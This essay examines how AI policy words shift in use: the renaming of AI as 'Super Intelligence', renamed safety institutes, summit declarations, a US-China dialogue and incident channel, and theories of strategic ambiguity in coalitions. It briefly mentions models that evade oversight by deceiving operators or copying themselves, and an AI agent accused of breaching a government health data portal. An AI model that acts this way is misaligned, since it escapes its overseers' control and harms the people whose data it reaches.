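Campaigners had relied on the older meaning of "superintelligence". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They disagreed about a great deal,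 but the statement's preamble made the scope of the ban clear. It described systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which excluded ordinary software such as spam filters.

On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI "superintelligence". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the target as "one type of AI" and reports that the two also want a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As Trump uses the word, their proposal would ban all AI, including the AI that the new department would oversee.

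| Sentence | Older meaning | Meaning in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Congress should ban superintelligence" | Stop companies from building a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet | Switch off chatbots, spam filters and software that reads X-rays |
| "Superintelligence risk is growing" | People are more likely to lose control to machines that outthink them | Some harm from AI is growing, perhaps biased hiring |
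| "America leads in superintelligence" | An American company will probably build it first | America has the best AI models now |
| "Hospitals should adopt superintelligence" | Impossible today | Buy more software |

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". In the older sense of the word, he was refusing to cooperate on controlling machines that might overpower everyone, including Americans. In Trump's sense, he was objecting to a world regulator for AI in general, including chatbots and X-ray software. He probably meant the second, because he also praised "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", and superintelligence in the older sense does not exist yet. But a diplomat who supported the 2025 prohibition could easily have understood the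 first.

In print, spelling could separate the two meanings, since the order uses two capitalised words ("Super Intelligence") while Bostrom and the campaigners write one ("superintelligence"). Listeners can't hear the difference, and news reports don't always preserve it. MeriTalk mostly spelled Trump's term as one word when it reported his speech.

The order makes a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss, though not legally harder to write, since a bill would have its own definition. If a pollster asked whether Congress should prohibit superintelligence, some people would now be answering about the chatbot on their phone. Chalmers's remedy, dropping the disputed word, works well here because the pollster could ask about "machines that outperform people at nearly everything" instead.

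### From CAISI to CAISSI

The US institute's mission text barely changed when its name changed. The table compares Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2025 statement with the text NIST has published for CAISSI.

| Part of the text | As CAISI | As CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems" | "Commercial SI systems" |
| Guidelines and standards | Security of "AI systems"; help from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of NIST | Security of "SI systems"; help from "NIST staff" |
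| Agreements and tests | "AI developers" and "AI capabilities" | "SI developers" and "SI capabilities" |
| Capabilities, adoption and competition | American, adversary and foreign "AI systems"; "AI competition" | The same, with "SI" |
| Vulnerabilities and foreign influence | Adversaries' "AI systems" | Adversaries' "SI systems" |
| Work with other agencies | Doesn't use "AI" | Unchanged |
| Foreign regulation and standards | American dominance of "AI standards", with the same laboratory | "SI standards", with "NIST staff" |

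The only other notable difference is that the text no longer mentions the laboratory. This might reflect a small reorganisation, and NIST may have made the edit before Trump signed the order. The text still includes the instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" and refers to the "Department of Defense", though Trump ordered the government in 2025 to call it the Department of War.

The 2025 renamings in London and Washington came with changes to each institute's remit, but the autumn 2026 renaming changed only the label. A reader who took the new label literally would misunderstand the institute's work. If "super intelligence" had Bostrom's meaning, the institute would have no systems to test and no developers to sign agreements with.

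Officials did more than replace "AI" with "SI", which would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. They chose the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation before standards and adds the word "Advancing". That might please the innovation camp, but none of the center's six functions changed to reflect this emphasis.

### The Pentagon and the president's threats

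The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that its programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted", according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

The public lost information when the office redesigned its site. By late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, where earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and battlefield intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the colonel in charge had left the post. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail". Trump's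 order didn't require the office to remove names, and the office could have removed them in any redesign. But it is now harder for a supplier or a member of Congress to find out who is responsible for Maven.

Trump also put the term in the name of Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December, officials met AI companies to discuss how to carry out the voluntary accord that executives had signed on the same day as the order (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). The talks covered controls on the models that companies are building now, which again fits the order's meaning of the term better than Bostrom's.

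The president's public statements have gone well beyond his own order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for using the old term instead of "super intelligence", and claimed that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he didn't say who would have to use it or how Atkins would compel them. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it might conceivably try to prescribe a word for their filings. It has no obvious power over the words a news presenter uses, and the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle to any attempt to control them.

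Billy Binion, a reporter for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compared Trump's demand to progressives' policing of language, citing "birthing person". The comparison is awkward for opponents of ideological bias in AI because Trump was now threatening to impose an approved vocabulary on people rather than chatbots.

### California keeps the old name

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a contrary order on 30 September, the day after Trump's. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* confirms that it requires state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The order still reads partly like a joke, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as "declaring the obvious".

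An order by California Governor Gavin Newsom, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, requires all agencies and departments under his authority to use "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", whatever the federal government calls it, unless that would be inconsistent with the law. The order doesn't bind companies, courts or the legislature. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a successor could revoke it.

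Both orders can apply to the same grant application. Suppose California's health department applies for a federal grant to test software that reads mammograms. Its staff must call the software AI, while the federal officials who read the application must call it SI and aren't supposed to acknowledge the other name. This will presumably be manageable, since the two terms currently have the same legal meaning at the federal level.

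In the order's preamble, Newsom argued that renaming a thing can't distract people from a failure to deal with its risks. He signed several worker protection laws on the same day. One bans employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone, and another requires written notice to workers when AI causes mass layoffs. The firing law would give workers the same protection if it said "super intelligence" instead of "AI", provided it defined the term the same way.

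### The definition still to come

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence". He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other laws. No draft seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't require publication.

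Under the instructions, the definition should reflect the capabilities in the order's first section, which describes frontier systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans do what was previously impossible. Taken literally, that would exclude much ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts benefit claims. Wiley's lawyers, however, think the administration may expand the existing definition to include frontier technologies. The existing definition already covers most of those, but a drafter could remove some doubts. It mentions "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" but not content, so a lawyer might dispute whether it covers a program that makes pictures. It also refers to objectives that people have set, so it is unclear whether it would cover a future system that chose its own.

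Only Congress can change the statute, and doing so would affect more than the name. Mondaq's list of laws that might need amending includes the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise NIST's standards work and federal AI research. Agencies have also used the current definition in contract requirements, reporting duties and grant programmes.

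If Congress narrowed the legal definition of AI to cover only frontier models, a contractor that must tell an agency about its use of AI might no longer have to disclose the program that sorts benefit claims. University research on small medical models could lose its eligibility for AI funding. The fairness and accountability camp would lose the most, since many of the systems it worries about are old and simple. A broader definition would cover more systems, and the innovation camp could complain that firms had to file AI paperwork for spreadsheet formulas.

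Wiley thinks Kratsios could include a law in the package that stops states from regulating AI, and such a law would reverse the camps' interests. A broad definition of "super intelligence" in that law would block state laws that a narrow one would leave in force, including those on hiring software. A civil rights lawyer might therefore want the term defined broadly in one section of a bill and narrowly in another.

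Trump can change what "SI" means within the executive branch without Congress, because the order's borrowed definition applies only until an act of Congress or a later presidential action supersedes it. If he adopted a narrow definition, the US institute's mission would shrink to the most capable systems, even if its wording stayed the same. Agencies would also have no approved name for something like a spam filter, because they must write "SI" where they used to write "AI", and a spam filter would no longer count as SI.

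## How have international summits and agreements used these words?

Governments have agreed about AI most easily when the text left its main words undefined. The United States and China both backed the declarations of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the fourth, in New Delhi in 2026. Of the two summit declarations in between, China stayed out of one and the United States out of the other. Fewer countries backed texts with specific measures, such as joint tests or thresholds for severe risk, and China backed none of them.

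### Four declarations

| Summit | Title | Risks named | Commitments | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias and privacy | Identify shared risks, build up evidence, develop national policies | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
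| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a separate ministerial statement | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Cooperate on safety science; propose thresholds for severe risk | 10 countries and the EU (declaration), 27 and the EU (ministers); the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Digital divides, concentrated markets, energy use, effects on jobs and on reliable information | Work on public-interest AI, energy and employment | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; China but not the US or UK |
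| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Mainly unequal access to AI | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addressed concerns held by most of the camps. It listed fairness, accountability and bias among the issues to address, and promised to promote innovation. Its strongest language was about frontier models, which it warned could cause "catastrophic" harm. It also allowed for countries to take different approaches, so Britain and China could both sign it without agreeing on what a safe chatbot may say about politics.

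The next day a smaller group went further. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records that ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies saw a need to work together on testing new models. China isn't on the list, and the statement doesn't show whether it declined or wasn't invited. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later.

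In Seoul, the leaders called for AI that was safe, innovative and inclusive. Their ministers were more precise in their own statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It described a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that escapes oversight by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The ministers wanted to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

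The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but is mostly about other subjects. "Safe" is now one adjective in a list, which HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports as "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Each camp can find its preferred word in the list, but an open model that anyone can download may be less secure, and the statement doesn't explain which quality should take priority when they conflict.

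Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports 58 countries, ThePrint adds the EU and the African Union, and HRD reports a total of 64. Late additions may explain the rest of the difference.

### Why Britain and America refused in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign, but for quite different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, the British objection was that the text was too vague and contained too little about danger.

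Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest American explanation in his speech to the summit. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. The promise about ideological bias comes from the opponents of censorship, and most of the rest comes from the innovation camp.

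Redrafting the text to satisfy Britain, with firmer language on governance and security threats, might well have made it less acceptable to Vance. Either government may also have had reasons it didn't give. Britain renamed its own institute three days later, and critics suspected that it wanted to stay close to Washington.

### New Delhi brings everyone back

A year later, the United States, China and Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune (2026) calls it nonbinding and describes its principles as inclusive, human-centric development. The summit's hosts counted endorsements from 88 countries and international organisations at adoption, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91.

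The declaration's full text, as printed by NewsX, opens with the belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Its passage on secure and trusted AI relies on voluntary measures led by industry. Vikaspedia also lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's main points. That emphasis probably made the text easier to sign for both an American administration that rejects world control of AI and a Chinese government that doesn't want foreigners to judge its censorship.

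The Seoul ministers would clearly have failed to carry out their plan if nobody had proposed a threshold by the time the French summit opened. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to carry out the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration still has value, because many of its signatories, particularly poorer countries, care more about getting access to AI than about frontier models, and they had gained less from the earlier summits. But its endorsement by 88 parties is weak evidence that they agree about safety.

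### A network drops "safety"

The countries most willing to test models together formed a separate body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In its founding *Mission Statement*, the network promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". Its four priorities were research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every stage of development.

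On 8 December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). Its ten members stayed the same: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). All of them except Kenya had also backed the Bletchley testing statement, as had Germany and Italy, which aren't separate members of the network.

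The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the network's name change to a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members had agreed on the change at a meeting in San Diego the week before, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The announcement didn't mention another obvious possible reason, which is that the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

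The network's earlier work had not focused especially on catastrophe. American, British and Singaporean specialists led its first joint test, which covered Meta's Llama 3.1 and examined its general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A second test in 2025 checked models' safeguards in ten languages. The third, that July, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. In all three, the members were partly testing their own methods, to see whether teams in different countries would get comparable results.

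Since the renaming, the network has mostly written about methods. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes as covering how to measure AI capabilities. A later meeting, in Seoul, produced another best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network does not seem to have published a joint test of a named model under its new name.

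| | As a network of "AI Safety Institutes" | As a network for "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | A common approach to AI safety | Stronger science of evaluation |
| Main published work | Three joint tests | Agreed practices and lists of open questions |
| What it leaves to members | What to do about a bad result | The same, and largely which harms to test for |

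The stated reason for the work has changed more than the work itself. The mission statement presented its priorities as crucial to "international AI safety". In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the aim is to "build trust and support confident adoption". The innovation camp would prefer the second reason, though a catastrophic risk researcher could use the same list of practices.

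The technical name plausibly made it easier for the American institute to keep working with members that had different aims. After Lutnick's complaints about censorship, an official might have found it awkward to ask for travel money to attend a meeting of AI safety institutes. NIST could publish the consensus on automated evaluations without using the word "safety", which its political leaders disliked. Other members, such as Australia and Japan, could still call their own bodies "AI Safety Institute".

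The timing counts somewhat against this explanation. The US institute stayed in the network for six months after its own name changed, taking part in the July exercise and the San Diego meeting while the network still had its old name. The old name evidently didn't drive the Americans out, though it might have done so later if the network had kept it.

The members' common interest in measurement is probably a better explanation than the name. An official who worries about bioweapons and one who wants to sell software in Nairobi both need to know whether a test gives the same result twice. They can agree on how many times to repeat a test and how to report the uncertainty without deciding which test to run. The new name describes this shared interest fairly accurately. It also means a country can be an active member without ever testing for the harms that led to the network's creation.

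### One dialogue, two names

The United States and China have never been in that network together. They held their first official talks on AI under the Trump administration's trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, each government announced a continuing dialogue, using its own name for it.

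*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the countries had established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to exchange views on SI's risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called these a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The rest of the wording matches closely, but the next exchange would take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

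The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of adopting the term. Two days later, a ministry spokesman still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

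The difference between the two names probably does little harm. Trump's order on terminology gives "super intelligence" the legal definition of AI, so the officials presumably know they are discussing the same technology.

The word "incident" is the same in both texts, but it is a bigger problem. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. VOA mentions that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a similar Chinese portal without causing damage, Triolo's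 trigger would require a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably wouldn't.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that China and the United States must agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour amounts to serious loss of control before they can coordinate. It also called for rules on how fast to report an incident, what to share, and what happens to a country that doesn't report one.

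Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a somewhat different agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes any promise about "safe" models even more uncertain, since Chinese officials may also test for politically sensitive answers.

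An agreed text of this kind can show that two governments want to talk, are willing to admit it publicly, and accept certain steps an outsider could check, such as setting up a channel. They may still disagree about whether a particular event counts as an incident. Translation makes such a disagreement harder to notice because each public reads the text in its own familiar terms. Treaty drafters reduce the problem by defining key words and stating which language version is authoritative, but the September announcements did neither.

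The next agreement had even less text. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving one version in which humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another in which "no major military operation" should start without a human. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

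A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile before any sailor can react would break the first version but not the second. Whether it would break Xinhua's version depends on whether switching the system on counts as control. The two governments can't settle this by checking the text, because no written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that armed forces need clearly defined limits on which decisions stay with people.

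The public could at least check whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed a meeting for November 27. On November 24, Gilad Abiri (2026) urged them in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting had taken place or what would count as an incident.

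## Does a shared but ambiguous word help or harm a coalition?

An ambiguous word makes a coalition easier to form, but someone eventually has to decide what the word covers, and members with no say in that decision can lose what they joined for. This happened to the fairness and accountability camp. The British and American AI safety institutes both survived a change of government, but officials in both countries left bias out of the new mandates.

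Scholars of organisations, science and law have made a good case for vagueness since the 1980s, but the term "AI safety" meets only some of the conditions their arguments depend on.

### Vague on purpose

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg challenged the usual advice that people in organisations should be as clear as possible. People at work have several goals, which often conflict, and he argued that they can be effective without always being clear. He called this "strategic ambiguity".

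An ambiguous word can unite people who interpret it differently, which Eisenberg called unified diversity. If a hospital's motto is "patients first", the surgeons may think it means shorter waiting lists and the nurses may think it means longer conversations, but both feel that they work for the same hospital. Ambiguity also makes change easier, because a new manager can reinterpret the motto without the fight that replacing it would cause.

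He also thought that ambiguity amplifies whatever people already believe about the speaker. Listeners who trust the speaker interpret a vague statement generously. This may help explain what happened to "safety" in Washington. Opponents of censorship distrusted the Biden administration, so they had little reason to interpret the name of its "AI Safety Institute" charitably. Yet the Trump administration nearly kept "Safety" in the institute's name, perhaps because officials found the word easier to trust when their own side used it.

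Finally, Eisenberg said that ambiguity preserves privileged positions. A powerful person who speaks vaguely can later deny having meant anything awkward. Evans (2009), reviewing his collected essays in *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, mentions his example of Oliver North, the White House aide who relied on "plausible denial" when he testified to Congress in the 1980s. Evans adds that critics have faulted Eisenberg for neglecting power. That is a serious gap when applying his theory to a coalition, because members rarely have equal influence over what the shared word comes to mean.

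There is some evidence that groups can act together under a vague goal. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school for three years as it pursued "internationalisation". Groups within the school never agreed on what this meant. A finance officer might have thought of fees from foreign students, while a professor might have thought of foreign journals. The groups moved back and forth between pressing their own interests and accommodating the school's, but they still acted collectively, at least for a time.

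Jarzabkowski and colleagues describe three kinds of ambiguity common in such places: people disagree about the goal, nobody has the authority to impose one, and nobody is sure which methods would achieve it. The coalition behind the US institute had all three. But staff at a business school share an employer and meet every week, so they can adjust to each other, while a trade association and a civil rights group that have signed the same letter may not speak again until they work on another.

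Public bodies have more groups to please than companies do, and they also have legal duties. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that vagueness can help such a body manage competing demands and can encourage varied and creative responses. Vagueness works better for grants than for tests. When the UK institute invited proposals on "systemic AI safety", it could welcome twenty interpretations and fund the best of them, whereas a laboratory that can run only one test has to choose one interpretation.

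### Skins, maps and field notes

Star and Griesemer (1989) found, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, that people can also cooperate around a shared object. They studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live. He needed specimens from amateur collectors who enjoyed camping trips and from trappers and farmers who wanted payment, but hardly any of them had to care about his theory.

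Star and Griesemer call the things that such groups share *boundary objects*. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but the object stays recognisable as it passes between them. California was a boundary object. The amateurs' maps showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps showed shaded "life zones", an ecological classification, but both had the same state border. Star and Griesemer call this combination of a shared outline and different contents "coincident boundaries".

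"AI safety" is like California in that the camps share the name but use it to cover different things. But everyone at the museum knew California's borders, while the camps also disagree about the boundaries of "AI safety", since some of them think bias is not part of it.

The museum also required collectors to preserve each animal in a set way and to record in a standard notebook where and when they had caught it. These rules were simple enough for someone with no training in biology to follow, yet strict enough that a biologist could rely on the results. They specified how to collect but not why, so two people with opposite views of evolution could supply equally useful specimens.

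In 2010 Star complained that many later writers had applied her concept of the boundary object to anything that people interpret differently, and had ignored the working arrangements that made the museum succeed. By her standard, the word "evaluation" by itself isn't a boundary object. The international network's list of agreed testing practices comes closer, because teams with different worries can follow the same rule about how many times to repeat a test. So does early access to an unreleased model, which a bias auditor and a biosecurity tester would both need to start work.

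### Agreeing on the result

Legal scholars have a similar idea, but it is stricter about what people must agree on. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest reason for it, without sharing any deep principle. Suppose two judges order a factory to pay for poisoning a stream. One believes polluters deserve to pay, and the other believes the payment will deter other factories. They can both sign a ruling that the factory violated its permit. When people can't agree on an abstraction, Sunstein says, they move to something more particular.

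AI policy camps have usually agreed on general words rather than particulars. They agreed on "evaluation" when they couldn't have agreed on a list of tests, and the broader word attracted more signatures but committed each signatory to less. Judges may agree on what should happen to a factory while disagreeing about why, but camps that share only the word "safety" may disagree about both the action and the reason for it. The coalition letter of October 2024 was a mixture, since its signatories also agreed on one specific proposal, a permanent testing body inside NIST.

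A defender of broad labels could reply that agreement on abstractions is sometimes useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) accepts that people who write constitutions depend on phrases whose meaning they haven't settled, such as "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law". But most constitutions come with courts, which hear both sides, publish their reasons and usually follow earlier rulings. The AI institutes have no equivalent. Peter Kyle used an announcement in Munich and a letter to a committee chair to settle what the British institute's mandate would cover.

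In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea of incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They wanted people who worry about present harms to work with people who worry about much more capable future systems. They argue that such an agreement makes sense when nobody can settle the underlying disagreement soon and the two sides share an urgent practical problem.

Stix and Maas give disinformation as one example. A campaigner might want to protect next year's election, while a catastrophic risk researcher might worry that a badly informed society will handle advanced AI badly. Both could support the same law. They also suggest rules for military AI, limits on surveillance and manipulation, and more caution about publishing research that others could misuse.

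They assume that experts have more influence when they act together, and cite three historical cases. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley gave the field a reputation for division and may have reduced its political influence. Genetics researchers who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards did better, as did the scientists whose campaign against missile defences helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three chosen cases can't show how often unity works. The missile scientists also agreed on concrete policies as well as a cause, so their success is weak evidence for the value of agreeing only on a word.

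Stix and Maas acknowledge that two groups who skip their deeper disagreement may not notice where their agreement ends until a new question divides them. They may also settle on one policy too early, when further argument would have led both to prefer another. The worst outcome, in their view, is a sloppy agreement on something like "responsible AI development", where people stop examining their differences and don't even get a policy in return. An agreement on a certification scheme that lists its safety tests would avoid this.

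They also warned that another group might define the problem first, since public discussion of AI was already drifting towards competition and arms races. Four years later, Howard Lutnick told the US institute to help secure American dominance of international standards. The warning was a good one, but disunity may not have caused this outcome, because the coalition of October 2024 had already formed around the institute by then.

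### Three camps and five tests

People might sensibly support a vague programme and then abandon it. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to fund AI evaluation.

- The fairness camp would accept tests for bias, cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- The catastrophic risk camp would accept tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act outside its operators' control.
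- The national security camp would accept tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and back doors in foreign models.

All three can truthfully say they support "evaluation". Between them, they want five different tests, but only cyber and bio are on every list.

The lists don't show how much each camp cares about each test. Suppose each camp divides ten points among the five tests according to how much it wants them, and campaigns for the bill only if it expects to get at least two points' worth of testing, because for less than that it would rather spend its time on other work.

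| Test funded | Fairness | Catastrophic risk | National security | Camps that keep supporting the programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 8 | 0 | 0 | Fairness |
| Cyber | 1 | 2 | 4 | Catastrophic risk, national security |
| Bio | 1 | 4 | 3 | Catastrophic risk, national security |
| Autonomy | 0 | 4 | 0 | Catastrophic risk |
| Foreign back doors | 0 | 0 | 3 | National security |

Now suppose there is money for only one test, and the bill doesn't specify which. If the camps think all five are equally likely, each expects 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points, so all three campaign for the bill, and none of them has misunderstood it. A bill that named any one test would lose at least one camp, because even cyber and bio, which all three accept, are worth only one point each to the fairness camp.

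The coalition lasts until the agency chooses what to fund. If the agency funds the bio test, the fairness camp gets one point and stops campaigning, although its members still approve of bio tests.

The calculation changes if the camps can guess who will choose the test. Suppose security officials will run the programme, and everyone expects a 40% chance each of the cyber test and the bio test, and a 20% chance of the test for back doors. The fairness camp now expects only 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points and doesn't join. The catastrophic risk camp expects 2.4 and the national security camp 3.4, so both still join. Ambiguity brings in only the camps that think they have a reasonable chance of getting their own meaning.

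With enough money for two tests, funding bias and bio would keep every camp further from leaving than funding cyber and bio, the content they share. Cyber and bio would give the three camps 2, 6 and 7 points, so the fairness camp would only just stay. Bias and bio would give them 9, 4 and 3, even though two of the camps don't want the bias test. Politicians call this kind of bargain logrolling. A definite deal that gives every camp something it cares about can hold a coalition together better than the overlap between their lists.

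The problem arises whenever one camp cares mostly about a test that the others don't want, so the exact numbers don't matter much. The fairness camp is in roughly that position with bias audits.

### What a poll can count

Pollsters who ask about a label combine support for different policies, as the vague bill does. In the Quinnipiac University poll that reporters cited when Trump renamed AI, 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails. A "guardrail" could be an age check for one person, a weapons test for another and a ban on politically slanted answers for a third. If the 71% were evenly divided among those three, each would be the first choice of fewer than 24% of the public. Total support for each could be much higher, because a parent who mainly wants age checks may also support weapons tests, but the 71% figure doesn't show how many people support each policy.

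Party breakdowns can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support "AI safety". The parties may agree, or many Democrats may be thinking of biased hiring software and many Republicans of Chinese spies. Parties can also split over the word "safety" yet agree on every test a pollster describes.

A pollster can measure the effect of a word by randomly assigning people to different wordings of the same question. One group might be asked about "AI safety testing", another about "AI security testing", and a third given only a description, such as checking whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Because the assignment is random, a large enough gap in support must come from the wording. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

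Wording can greatly affect how people answer a question. For decades, the General Social Survey, an American poll, has asked some people whether the government spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Far more people say "too little" when asked about "assistance to the poor". The result is hard to interpret because some people may simply dislike the word "welfare", while others may picture different programmes when they hear it.

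A poll comparing "safety" with "security" would have the same difficulty, so the pollster should also ask people what kind of testing they had in mind. Kyle needed evidence like this when he wrote that the public expected the UK institute to focus on security.

### Safety or just capability?

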